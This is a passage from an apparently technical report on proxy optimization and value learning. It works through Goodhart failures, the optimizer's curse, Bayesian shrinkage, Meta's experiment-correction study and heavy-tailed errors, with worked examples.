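Demski expects trouble at that stage because the best-looking plans tend to be unfamiliar ones. The hypotheses give similar scores to plans like those people have already judged, but their scores differ much more on unfamiliar plans, and there are far more of those. A hard search may therefore find a strange plan that scores extraordinarily well under many hypotheses and terribly under a few. He writes that the agent does have hypotheses that score the plan badly, but they "just happen to be out-voted."

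Maxwell was partly inclined to say that an agent that has learned all it can should simply maximize expected utility. He also suggested forbidding any plan with at least a 5 percent chance of falling below some level, but disliked that both the percentage and the level would be arbitrary. Demski claimed only that nobody had made a clear case that maximizing is safe, not that it is wrong.

Asking questions postpones the point at which the agent acts as if it were certain, and it improves the function the agent ends up with. But the agent asks only where its hypotheses disagree about what to do. If all of them are wrong about a plan in the same way, the agent estimates that asking about it has no value, so allowing more questions would not help.

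### Two meanings of "nearly right"

Demski's intuition rests on the claim that nearly right functions are unsafe to optimize. This is false if "nearly right" means close to the truth everywhere. Suppose a proxy p never differs from the true utility U by more than e. Let b be the truly best action and c the action with the highest proxy score. Then

U(c) ≥ p(c) − e ≥ p(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e.

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because c has the highest proxy score. So the agent loses at most 2e compared with the best action, however hard it searches. The loss reaches 2e when the proxy underrates the best action by e and overrates the chosen one by e.

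If every value hypothesis is within e of the truth everywhere, so is their posterior mean. If the true hypothesis has weight w and the others are off by at most E, the mean is off by at most (1 − w) × E. Averaging is therefore safe when the hypotheses are close enough to one another, even if the true one has a small weight.

"Nearly right" can also mean right in nearly all cases, which is a much weaker condition. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who deploy an agent if its values match human values in all but a fraction β of possible states. All values lie between 0 and 1. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives human value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimization. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a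 catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β allows even one wrong state.

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one train at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. A proxy can agree with people on the first three settings and rate the crash at 1.0. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 99.9 percent of them and still lead to the worst one. The test can be looser if people consider several states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. In a second model, with a continuous range of states, catastrophic proxies can pass the test however strict it is.

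These results show that a catastrophic proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one, and they concern a single function. Averaging can prevent the crash at the junction. If the agent gives the human scores, which are the true ones here, probability w and the catastrophic proxy the rest, the crash has an average score of 1 − w, so the agent chooses it only if w is below 0.1. This threshold is well below one half because the two functions agree about everything else.

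Averaging can work even when no hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent has 100 equally probable hypotheses about the ten-switch junction, each wrong about a different setting. No mistake can move any average by more than 0.01, so by the argument above the agent loses at most 0.02. If all 100 are wrong about the same setting, the average is as wrong as any one of them and may lead to the crash. Demski's description, a mixture of nearly right functions, fits both averages, though only the second is dangerous.

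### Formal results on optimizing a proxy

Formal work on proxies has mostly studied a single fixed function, but an average over hypotheses is also a single fixed function once learning stops, so the results apply to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the effect of optimizing a measure depends heavily on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Other results concern the geometry of the agent's options and what the proxy leaves out.

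Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one, then optimized it with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

Geometry can explain why pursuing a proxy reward may at first raise the true reward and later lower it. Each way of behaving is a point in a space of many dimensions, given by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the agent reaches a side of the shape. The agent then has to move along that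 side, which may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is larger.

A posterior mean reward is also a direction, so it can fail in the same way. Whether averaging helps depends on how it changes the angle to the true reward. Suppose each of 100 hypotheses points 45 degrees away from the truth, and their errors are at right angles to one another. The average then points about 6 degrees away. If all the hypotheses share the same error, the average is still 45 degrees away.

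Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early. A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop when further optimization might lower some reward within that angle. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. At the stopping point, one candidate reward is about to fall while most of the others would keep rising. An averaging agent would generally keep going, which is better if its probabilities are right but risks lowering the true reward if they aren't.

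*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, resources limit how much of each is possible, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent could otherwise reduce it further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards. The paper also gives a condition under which the loss to people can be arbitrarily large, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

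In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth accepts the result about omitted attributes but objects to this condition. The condition doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they started, because the lowest possible level may not be very low. It also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those functions too.

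Neth's example has two features, happiness and beauty, and true utility is their sum. Neither can go below zero, and raising a feature to level x uses 2^x units of a total budget of 20. Optimizing happiness alone gives a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. This raises true utility if the world started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but lowers it if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6.

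He proposes a condition called Actual Balance to separate such cases. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are today. The result covers only the long run, not how soon the loss arrives.

Averaging over hypotheses changes this example a good deal. Suppose the agent gives some probability to the true hypothesis, that happiness and beauty both count, and the rest to the hypothesis that only happiness counts. Maximizing the posterior mean then gives these results:

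| Probability of the true hypothesis | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.2 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

A probability of 20 percent recovers most of what the simple proxy loses, but the result is still slightly worse than starting with 3 of each. The robot gave nothing to a hypothesis with a probability of 49.9 percent, but here each further unit of happiness is harder to produce, so a little beauty is easy to produce by comparison. Below a probability of about 5 percent, even a little beauty is no longer worthwhile, so the amount falls to zero.

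Suppose people also value friendship, but neither hypothesis includes it. The average then omits it too, so the result about omitted attributes applies. If optimization converges, friendship ends at its minimum, no matter how the agent divides its probability between the two hypotheses. Neth similarly notes that several proxies used together can still miss features that nobody can measure.

Demski is right that the average is another proxy, but whether it is a dangerous one depends on the mistakes in the agent's hypotheses. Averaging dilutes mistakes that differ between hypotheses and preserves mistakes they all share. Which kind an agent has depends on where its hypotheses came from and how far its search goes beyond the cases that shaped them.

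## How far shrinkage removes regressional overestimation

Averaging over value hypotheses handles regressional failure better than any other type of Goodhart failure. The mistakes come from random error that varies between options, and a designer can often measure its typical size. Decision analysts and statisticians have long studied the problem and have produced exact results and some tests on real experiments. Shrinkage, a simple correction, removes the overestimate if the agent has the right prior, but if the prior is wrong, part of the overestimate remains and grows as the agent searches through more options.

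### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the study, the recommended option will tend to be worth less than its estimate.

In the simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options the highest estimate averages about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

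The general proof is short. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best, and write v for an estimate and U for a true value. Then

U(k) − v(k) ≤ U(k) − v(b) ≤ U(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because b is truly best. The right-hand side averages 0 because the estimate for b is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the surprise after the choice, averages 0 or less. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives this proof, adds that the average is 0 only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option.

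The optimizer's curse should therefore fade as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values were evenly spaced, but their simulation contained an error. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) found that the disappointment is much larger than they had first reported and fades more slowly.

| Distance between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment, 2006 paper | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
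|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the true values are 1 apart, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. Even correct picks are overestimated on average, because the best option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its own error is favorable.

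### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which they call "disciplined skepticism". This is a simple case of maximizing posterior mean utility. Each possible true value of an option is a hypothesis, the estimate is the evidence, and the agent averages over the hypotheses before comparing options.

Let 0 stand for the value of a typical option, and let the true values vary around it with variance t. Each estimate v is the true value plus an error with variance s, and both distributions are normal. The agent then has two pieces of information about an option, the prior mean of 0 and the estimate v. Bayes' rule for normal distributions weights each by one divided by its variance, so

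posterior mean = (0 × 1/t + v × 1/s) / (1/t + 1/s) = v × t/(t + s).

If the error varies as much as the true values do, the agent halves every estimate. It barely changes a very precise estimate and pulls a very noisy one almost to 0. With t = 1 and s = 4, the formula gives one fifth, the factor in Senn's drug simulation. If typical options are worth something other than 0, the agent multiplies the estimate's distance from the typical value by the same factor.

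If the true values of the three options now vary with variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth about 0.60 on average. The agent halves the estimate, so its forecast is right on average.

In this example, shrinkage changes the forecast but not the choice. When every estimate has the same noise and the same prior, the agent multiplies them all by the same positive fraction, which leaves their order unchanged.

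The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose we compare two hotels by their guest ratings, measured in points above a typical hotel. True hotel quality has variance 1, and a single rating has error variance 4. Averaging n independent ratings divides the error variance by n. One hotel has a single rating of 3, so its error variance s is 4. The other has 16 ratings that average 2, so its s is 4/16, or 0.25.

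| Hotel | Estimate v | Error variance s | Fraction kept, t/(t + s) | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sixteen ratings | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Anna would book the first hotel based on the raw ratings, but after shrinking them she books the second, which is a full point better on average.

Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post, that the curse is that the naive forecast is too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions". He and two colleagues published related work in 2007 on plans made up of many choices between two options. If a planner picks the better-looking option each time and adds up the estimates, the total overstates the plan's value. A company that sets its budget by that total will overspend, even if it made every choice correctly. Gelman's description fits cases where the errors in the estimates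 are about equally large. It doesn't fit Anna's hotels, where the raw ratings would have led her to the worse one.

### When the prior is wrong

The formula depends on t, the spread of the true values, which nobody observes directly. If s is 1 and the agent believes t is 1 when it is really 0.25, it shrinks an estimate of 3 to 1.5, but the right answer is 3 × 0.25/1.25, or 0.6.

An agent with these beliefs shrinks every estimate to half its value when it should shrink it to a fifth. Its forecast is therefore too high by three tenths of the estimate, and this error grows with the number of options searched because the highest estimate rises. The table gives averages over many searches with this mistaken prior.

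| Options searched | Highest estimate | Forecast after shrinkage | True value of the chosen option | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 2.28 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 1.81 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 1.63 |

The number of options doesn't affect the agent's accuracy if its joint distribution is correct, but if its prior is wrong, searching more options makes its forecast worse. The true value of the chosen option still rises as the search widens, so this is the benign case in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense.

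If all the options have the same noise and cost nothing, the agent in the table still makes the right choice. It can lose when its decision depends on the size of the forecast. If it has to pay 1 for the option with an estimate of 3, it expects to gain 0.5 but loses 0.4 on average. If it pays its full forecast, it loses the whole overestimate, so an agent that searched a million options would overpay by 1.63.

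The wrong prior also leads to bad choices when some options are measured with more noise than others. Suppose the same agent searches 1,000 options with an error variance of 1 and another 1,000 with an error variance of 0.25. On average, it values the best-looking option in the noisy group at 1.81 and the best-looking one in the precise group at 1.83, so it picks the noisy one almost half the time. But the noisy option's true value averages about 0.72, and the precise one's about 1.15. With only three options in each group, the difference in true value is about 0.11 instead of 0.42.

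*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a puzzle that leads to the same conclusion. An agent with a very wide prior hardly shrinks its raw estimates, so its posterior means are nearly equal to them. The raw estimates suffer from the optimizer's curse, yet the proof shows that posterior means don't. The proof averages over the true values twice, once for the agent's forecast and once for the actual result, and it assumes that both averages use the same prior. If the true values really were spread that widely, they would be so far apart that the agent would almost never pick the wrong option.

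The post adds that people's priors are generally wider than the truth because they express ignorance, so in practice some of the bias remains. Demski notes that the obvious fix for an overconfident agent is to give it a broad distribution over value hypotheses, but for regressional failure a broad prior makes the agent trust its estimates too much. A prior that is too narrow is no safer, because it shrinks estimates too much. If t is really 1 and the agent believes it is 0.25, the agent shrinks an estimate of 3 to 0.6 when 1.5 is right, and it may reject a good option as not worth its price.

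### Calibration as a separate guarantee

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) described regressional failure as apparently the easiest of the four to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes!" Demski had made the same claim in the essay *Robust Delegation*, but he withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he writes that Bayes' rule does not fully beat even regressional failure.

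His reason is that a Bayesian's forecasts are sure to be calibrated only if the prior is right. An agent can see over many observations that its estimates are consistently too high, update on those observations, and still make the same mistake. For example, if the agent that believes t is 1 treats t as a known constant, it will keep forecasting half of every winning estimate, even though the results average a fifth of those estimates. It learns about each option separately, but it can't learn that t is 0.25 because it gives that value no probability.

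A designer could add a hypothesis for each possible value of t. The agent would then learn the right one from experience, provided that the hypotheses include it and that the true values are normally distributed. This again assumes realizability, but for the prior instead of the values.

Demski distinguishes this from calibrated learning, in which a learner compares its past forecasts with the results and corrects any consistent gap. In his example, options with forecasts above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers those forecasts to 0.5 without needing to know why they were wrong, so its top choices become options with forecasts of about 0.989. Demski points out that this correction rule is hard to express as a hypothesis about the data, so a calibrated learner may not be Bayesian.

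A calibrated learner needs to see results, and it is guaranteed only to become calibrated eventually. Demski says it therefore does not address extremal failure, because an agent rarely sees results for extreme values. It can also forecast accurately and still choose badly. The agent that searched a noisy group and a precise group valued the best-looking option in each at about 1.8. A learner that corrects forecasts only by their size would lower both values to the same number and still choose the noisy option almost half the time. To avoid this, it would have to keep a separate record for each level of noise.

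A commenter asked Demski why an overestimate matters if the option with the highest score is still the best one. Demski agreed that a single correction made right before the choice can't change the decision if it keeps the options in the same order. But forecasts often feed into earlier steps, such as deciding whether to pay to keep access to a category of options that the agent tends to overrate.

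The optimizer's curse affects every update in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. To update an estimate, it uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the state the action led to. That highest estimate is too high on average, and the update carries the excess back to the earlier action. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates learned from different data. It picks the best next action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* reports that Double Q-learning converged faster than Q-learning in van Hasselt's experiments.

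### What shrinkage cannot recover

Shrinkage can correct the forecast, but it can't stop an agent from missing better options, even with the right prior. In that sense Manheim and Garrabrant are right that regressional failure is unavoidable. With t and s both equal to 1, the best of three options is worth 0.85 on average, but the option with the highest estimate is worth 0.60. With 30 options the figures are 2.04 and 1.44. Shrinkage recovers none of this difference, because it leaves the order of equally noisy estimates unchanged. Only better measurements would reduce it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls such a loss "irreducible error".

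If doing nothing is worth 0, the agent acts only when the posterior mean is above 0. When the prior is right, the agent therefore gains on average, although some of its choices will turn out badly. With a wrong prior it can lose on average, as with the option that required giving up 1 and was worth 0.6.

### Tests on online experiments

Companies that test product changes on some users and launch those that perform best face the optimizer's curse on a large scale. In November 2025, Mudd and colleagues at Meta proposed a way to correct the inflated estimates, and they published a longer account in March 2026.

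They compared three kinds of estimate. Face value is the raw result. Global shrinkage is the formula v × t/(t + s), with one value of t for all experiments that the company works out from its past results. Hybrid shrinkage, their own proposal, gives each experiment its own prior variance, which depends on how large its estimate is. If the prior mean is 0, that variance is

(v² + t)/4.

A large estimate raises its own prior variance and so shrinks less. With t = 1 and s = 1, an estimate of 3 gets a prior variance of 2.5, and the hybrid method multiplies it by 2.5/3.5, for a forecast of about 2.1. Global shrinkage gives 1.5. For an estimate of 10, the hybrid forecast is about 9.6 and the global one is 5.

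Mudd and colleagues first simulated 10,000 experiments in which the prior was correct and kept those that passed a significance test. The face-value estimates were too high, while the global shrinkage estimates were right on average at every selection threshold they tried. They then violated the assumptions in three ways.

In one set of simulations, the analysis assumed that changes have an average effect of 0 when the true average was higher. Global shrinkage did worse as the true average rose, because it pulled good results down toward 0. In another set, very large true effects were more common than under a normal distribution. In the most extreme of these simulations, global shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage.

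In the last set, the company launched a change only if it did well on two related measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analyst looked only at revenue. Global shrinkage again pulled the estimates down too far as the correlation between the measures grew. A change that passes the test on clicks is more likely to have a real effect on revenue, but the analyst ignored that evidence. The earlier result that selection needs no extra correction therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent uses everything it saw.

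Hybrid shrinkage had a smaller average error than face value in all three sets. Global shrinkage was better than hybrid shrinkage when the prior was right or nearly right, and had the smaller squared error in the simulations with two measures.

Mudd and colleagues also compared estimates from 167 real Meta experiments with the results when Meta ran the same experiments again on new users. The average gap between estimate and repeat, in thousandths of the measured ratio between the two groups of users, was 1.280 at face value, 1.121 with global shrinkage and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage. The hybrid method cut the gap by about a fifth. Some gap would remain under any method because the repeats are noisy too. In the 2025 paper, the 90 percent intervals of all three methods contained the later result 91 or 92 percent of the time, so even the face-value intervals were about right in these data.

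This is good evidence that shrinkage makes forecasts more accurate in a setting with many similar past cases, though Meta's researchers ran the test on the company's own experiments. It gives less support to using the hybrid method for an agent that searches very hard. With t and s equal to 1, the hybrid formula never lowers an estimate by more than about 0.9, however large the estimate is. For the earlier agent that believes t is 1 when it is 0.25 and searches a million options, the winning estimate averages 5.44. The hybrid method lowers this only to about 4.8, while global shrinkage lowers it to 2.72, compared with a true value of 1.09.

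The method preserves large real effects, which are plausible for a company whose changes are occasionally very successful, but it also lets large errors through. Whether an extreme estimate is more likely to reflect a real effect or an error depends on the tails of the distributions of true values and errors.

### Where the prior comes from

If the prior is right, the proof shows that posterior means stay accurate after selection. This answers a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* who objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. Another commenter's objection is harder to dismiss, because the correction depends on knowledge of the true values and the noise, and at worst it hides old mistakes.

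One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the options themselves, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. A game from the same comments illustrates this. Each box holds some gold coins and is labeled with two numbers. The first is the coin count plus the roll of one die minus the roll of another. The second is the number of sides on each die. One box reads 50 with one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

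The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes, including the one that reads 60. A player who doesn't know this can still work out that the nine readings average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The two twenty-sided dice contribute 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for t, the real variation between boxes. The player should therefore keep only about 7 percent of each reading's distance from the average, which lowers the estimate for the box that reads 60 to 49.4. Because this is just below 50, the player correctly takes the sure box.

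The margin is small because nine readings give only a rough estimate of the variance, which could easily have come out at 100. The player would then have estimated t at 33.5, kept a third of the distance, reduced 60 to 52.4, and made the wrong choice. Meta can estimate t much more reliably because it has many past experiments.

Someone with a single estimate and no comparable cases needs a default prior. In his blog post *The shrinkage trilogy* (2020), Gelman criticizes the habit of leaving out the prior for the quantity an analyst cares most about. He argues that uncertainty about that quantity is often large, so prior information makes a difference. The post presents three papers by the statistician Erik van Zwet and co-authors, one of which proposes default priors whose width depends on the standard error of the estimate.

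This default makes sense for a single study, but it can undo the benefit of shrinkage when choosing between options. If the prior is centered on 0 and its variance is always a fixed multiple of s, then t/(t + s) is the same for every option, so shrinkage never changes their order, no matter how much their noise differs. With t always equal to s, Anna's hotels would score 1.5 and 1, and she would book the one with a single rating.

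Finding a prior is harder for an agent that is uncertain about what people want than for Meta's analysts, who can look up how large the effects of past changes turned out to be. The agent would need a record of how far earlier guesses about human values were from the truth. Armstrong's robot has a simple record of this kind, because people have repeatedly underestimated how many objects they value. Demski thought this example suggested calibration.

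*AISC team report* gives two reasons to doubt that an agent could have the ideal prior in general. The best actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have a lot of data about the true value, so the agent depends heavily on its prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is. The agent may also lack the computing power to work out the exact distribution.

### Checking forecasts against results

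An agent can also get an unbiased forecast without a prior by splitting its evidence to make two independent estimates of each option. It chooses with one set of estimates and takes its forecast from the other. The errors in the second set did not influence the choice, so they still average 0 for the chosen option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recommends this for machine learning, where people often use the same data to select the best model and to judge how good it is.

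Choosing with only half the evidence leads to a worse choice. If t is 1 and all the evidence together has an error variance of 1, each half has an error variance of 2. The option that looks best of three is then worth about 0.49 on average, instead of 0.60 with all the evidence. One alternative is to choose with all the evidence and then measure the leading option again. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommended something close to this: putting most of the effort into testing whether the option that looks best is really that good.

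The same idea could be used to test how well shrinkage works for a particular agent. An evaluator would record the agent's forecast for each option it chose, then measure the option's actual value. For an agent with the right prior, the average gap between forecast and actual value would be about 0 whether it had searched three options or a thousand. For the agent that believes t is 1 when it is 0.25, the average gap would be 0.28 with three options and 1.09 with a thousand. If each measurement had an error variance of 1, distinguishing the gap from chance would take about sixty choices among three options, but only four or five among a thousand.

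The results have to measure what people want. When Meta repeated its experiments, it measured the same business metrics on new users, so repeating them can detect random error but not a metric that fails to track what matters. If a change raises clicks but makes users unhappy, both runs will show a success. Anna can instead ask her father after each trip whether he enjoyed it. Over many trips, she would learn whether, and by how much, she tends to expect too much. Such a record is of little use for a choice that an agent makes only once and cannot reverse, because the first result comes too late to correct the forecast.

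## Extremal failure and what the hypotheses say about the tails

Shrinkage works well for a company that tests product changes because each new change resembles many old ones. Extremal failure occurs when a hard search reaches options unlike those already observed. An agent that averages over value hypotheses has no observations of these options, so its scores for them depend on what each hypothesis implies about them and how much weight that hypothesis has.

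### A bend that past evidence cannot reveal

Suppose Anna's father has been on many walking holidays of up to ten days, and each extra day has added one point to his enjoyment. Anna is choosing the length of his next trek, which can be up to 30 days. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the steady hypothesis, under which each day after the tenth also adds a point, and 0.1 to the bend hypothesis, under which he wears out after ten days and each further day takes away k points.

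This is a regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The hypotheses make identical predictions for treks of up to ten days, so each report of such a trek multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many reports there are.

Each day beyond the tenth changes the posterior mean by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × k, which is negative only if k exceeds 9. With k = 12, the mean falls by 0.3 a day, so Anna books ten days. With k = 5, it rises by 0.4 a day, so she books all thirty. The posterior mean is then 18, although the trek scores −90 under the bend hypothesis.

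If the bend hypothesis has probability w, the agent stops at the bend only if k exceeds (1 − w)/w. This threshold is 1 when w is 0.5 and 99 when w is 0.01. An agent with no such hypothesis would never stop, and having one is enough only if the bend is steep enough for the probability assigned to it.

If the probability of 0.1 is right, thirty days is the better choice on average when k is 5, because nine fathers in ten get 30 points and one gets −90, for an average of 18. But if half of all fathers wear out, the thirty-day trek averages −30, while ten days would have given 10. Anna's forecast is then 48 points too high, and the error grows by 2.4 points with each extra day. By comparison, the wrong prior in the shrinkage example led to an overestimate of only 1.63 after a search through a million options.

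The data can't correct the weight on the bend hypothesis, so that weight comes entirely from the prior. The bend hypothesis needs two extra numbers, for where the bend is and how steep the fall is, and many priors favor simpler hypotheses. If an agent halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description, and these numbers together take ten bits, k would have to exceed 1,024 before the agent stopped. Armstrong's worry that complicated truths get too little probability applies fully here.

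Manheim and Garrabrant's other kind of extremal failure, model insufficiency, is easier to detect. Suppose a trek of x days is really worth x − x²/40, which peaks at twenty days. At ten days the curve gives 7.5 and the steady hypothesis gives 10. If the father's reports have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, four reports on ten-day treks would typically shift the odds toward the curve by a factor of about 270,000. This works only if the agent already had the curve among its hypotheses.

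### Errors that are occasionally huge

The tail can also matter in the agent's evidence. Suppose hotels' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Anna gets one reading of each hotel's value. If the error in a reading is normal with variance 1, the shrinkage formula halves the reading, so a reading of 10 gives a posterior mean of 5.

Now suppose that one reading in a hundred comes from a broken source, whose error has a standard deviation of 100. Under normal errors alone, a reading of 10 or more would occur less than once in a trillion readings. A broken source is a far more likely explanation, and a broken reading carries almost no information about the hotel, so the posterior mean falls to about 0.001.

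| Reading | Posterior mean if all errors are ordinary | Posterior mean if 1 in 100 readings is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.001 |

The two models hardly differ at a reading of 2, where most of the data lie. Above a reading of about 5, a higher reading should lower the estimate of the hotel's quality. An agent that believes all errors are ordinary will still pick the hotel with the highest reading it can find. The next table compares this agent's average results over many searches with those of an agent that knows about the broken readings.

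| Hotels searched | Chance of at least one broken reading | True value if the agent picks the highest reading | True value if the agent allows for broken readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 2.2 |

With a thousand hotels, the first agent expects its choice to be worth about 75, but on average it gets what a random hotel would have given. It would have done better by searching fewer hotels. A small test would probably not show either agent a difference, because fifty readings have about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including no broken one. Anna would need about 460 readings to have a 99 percent chance of getting a broken one. If one reading in ten thousand were broken, she would need about 46,000, while a search through a million hotels would include about a hundred broken readings.

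This example is still more favorable to averaging than the trek. Suppose Anna gives the broken-source model a probability of only one in a million. A reading of 10 is such strong evidence of a broken source that the posterior mean drops to about 0.45. At one in ten million, it's about 2.5. The tail hypothesis needs only a tiny weight here because the extreme option's reading is itself evidence for that hypothesis, whereas the father gets no such evidence about the thirty-day trek until he is already on it.

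### Theorems on heavy-tailed error

Several papers give general conditions under which large errors make a search fail. In these papers, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws are the standard example. A distribution is light-tailed if that chance falls at least exponentially, as it does for the normal distribution.

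El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and select the options with the top scores. Their first five theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and the sixth drops that assumption. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same kind of selection and also the training of language models. The table states the results on selection, and one result from Majka and El-Mhamdi, in this report's terms.

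| Source | True utility | Error | Independent? | Average true utility as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | Rises, then stays level |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Normal | Normal | Yes | Keeps rising |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Yes | Rises, then falls back to the starting average |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Yes | Keeps rising |
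| Kwa and colleagues | Finite average, much thinner tail than the error | Heavy-tailed | Yes | Falls back to the starting average |
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite average, no upper limit | Thinner tail than any exponential | Yes | Rises without limit |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | No lower limit | Power law, with thicker tails where utility is lower | No | Falls without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential, minimum 0 | Power law, larger where utility is small | No | Falls to 0 |

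If the error is independent of true utility, an option with higher true utility has a better chance of passing any threshold, so the options that pass can't be worse on average than the options as a whole. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the errors are larger or more variable where true utility is low. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sixth theorem, selection does worse than a random pick even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility.

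Light tails don't guarantee a good result either if the error depends on the true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true utility is within 1 of its average, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then nearly all come from mediocre options with large errors. They say that the average true utility of the selected options tends to 0 as the score threshold rises, though a direct calculation gives a limit of 1. In either case the average stays bounded, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without bound.

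Dependence between the goal and the error can also help. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's normal case, where the goal has variance 3 and the error has variance 1, options that pass a high threshold achieve on average about 83 percent of it if the covariance is −0.5, 75 percent if the error is independent, and 70 percent if the covariance is 0.5. The effect of the tails is reversed in the power-law case in the table, where thinner tails in the error make the true utility collapse faster. At a threshold of 10, with the error's minimum set to 1, the average goal value is roughly 1/100 when the tail exponent is 3 and 1/10,000 when it is 5.

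All these results describe a limit that an actual search may never approach. In the hotel example, the broken source's error is normal and therefore light-tailed, so the theorems imply that a hard enough search will find excellent hotels. Finding them would take readings of around 10,000, or a hundred standard deviations of the broken source's error, and over any range a search could reach, the source behaves as though it had heavy tails.

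The theorems also describe an agent that ranks options by the raw score. An agent that averages with the right model of the errors would rank them by posterior mean, and would stop trusting high readings at the right point. So averaging fails when the agent's beliefs about the tails are wrong. Heavy tails alone don't make it fail, but they do reduce how much any agent can gain from a search.

### Keeping close to the starting point

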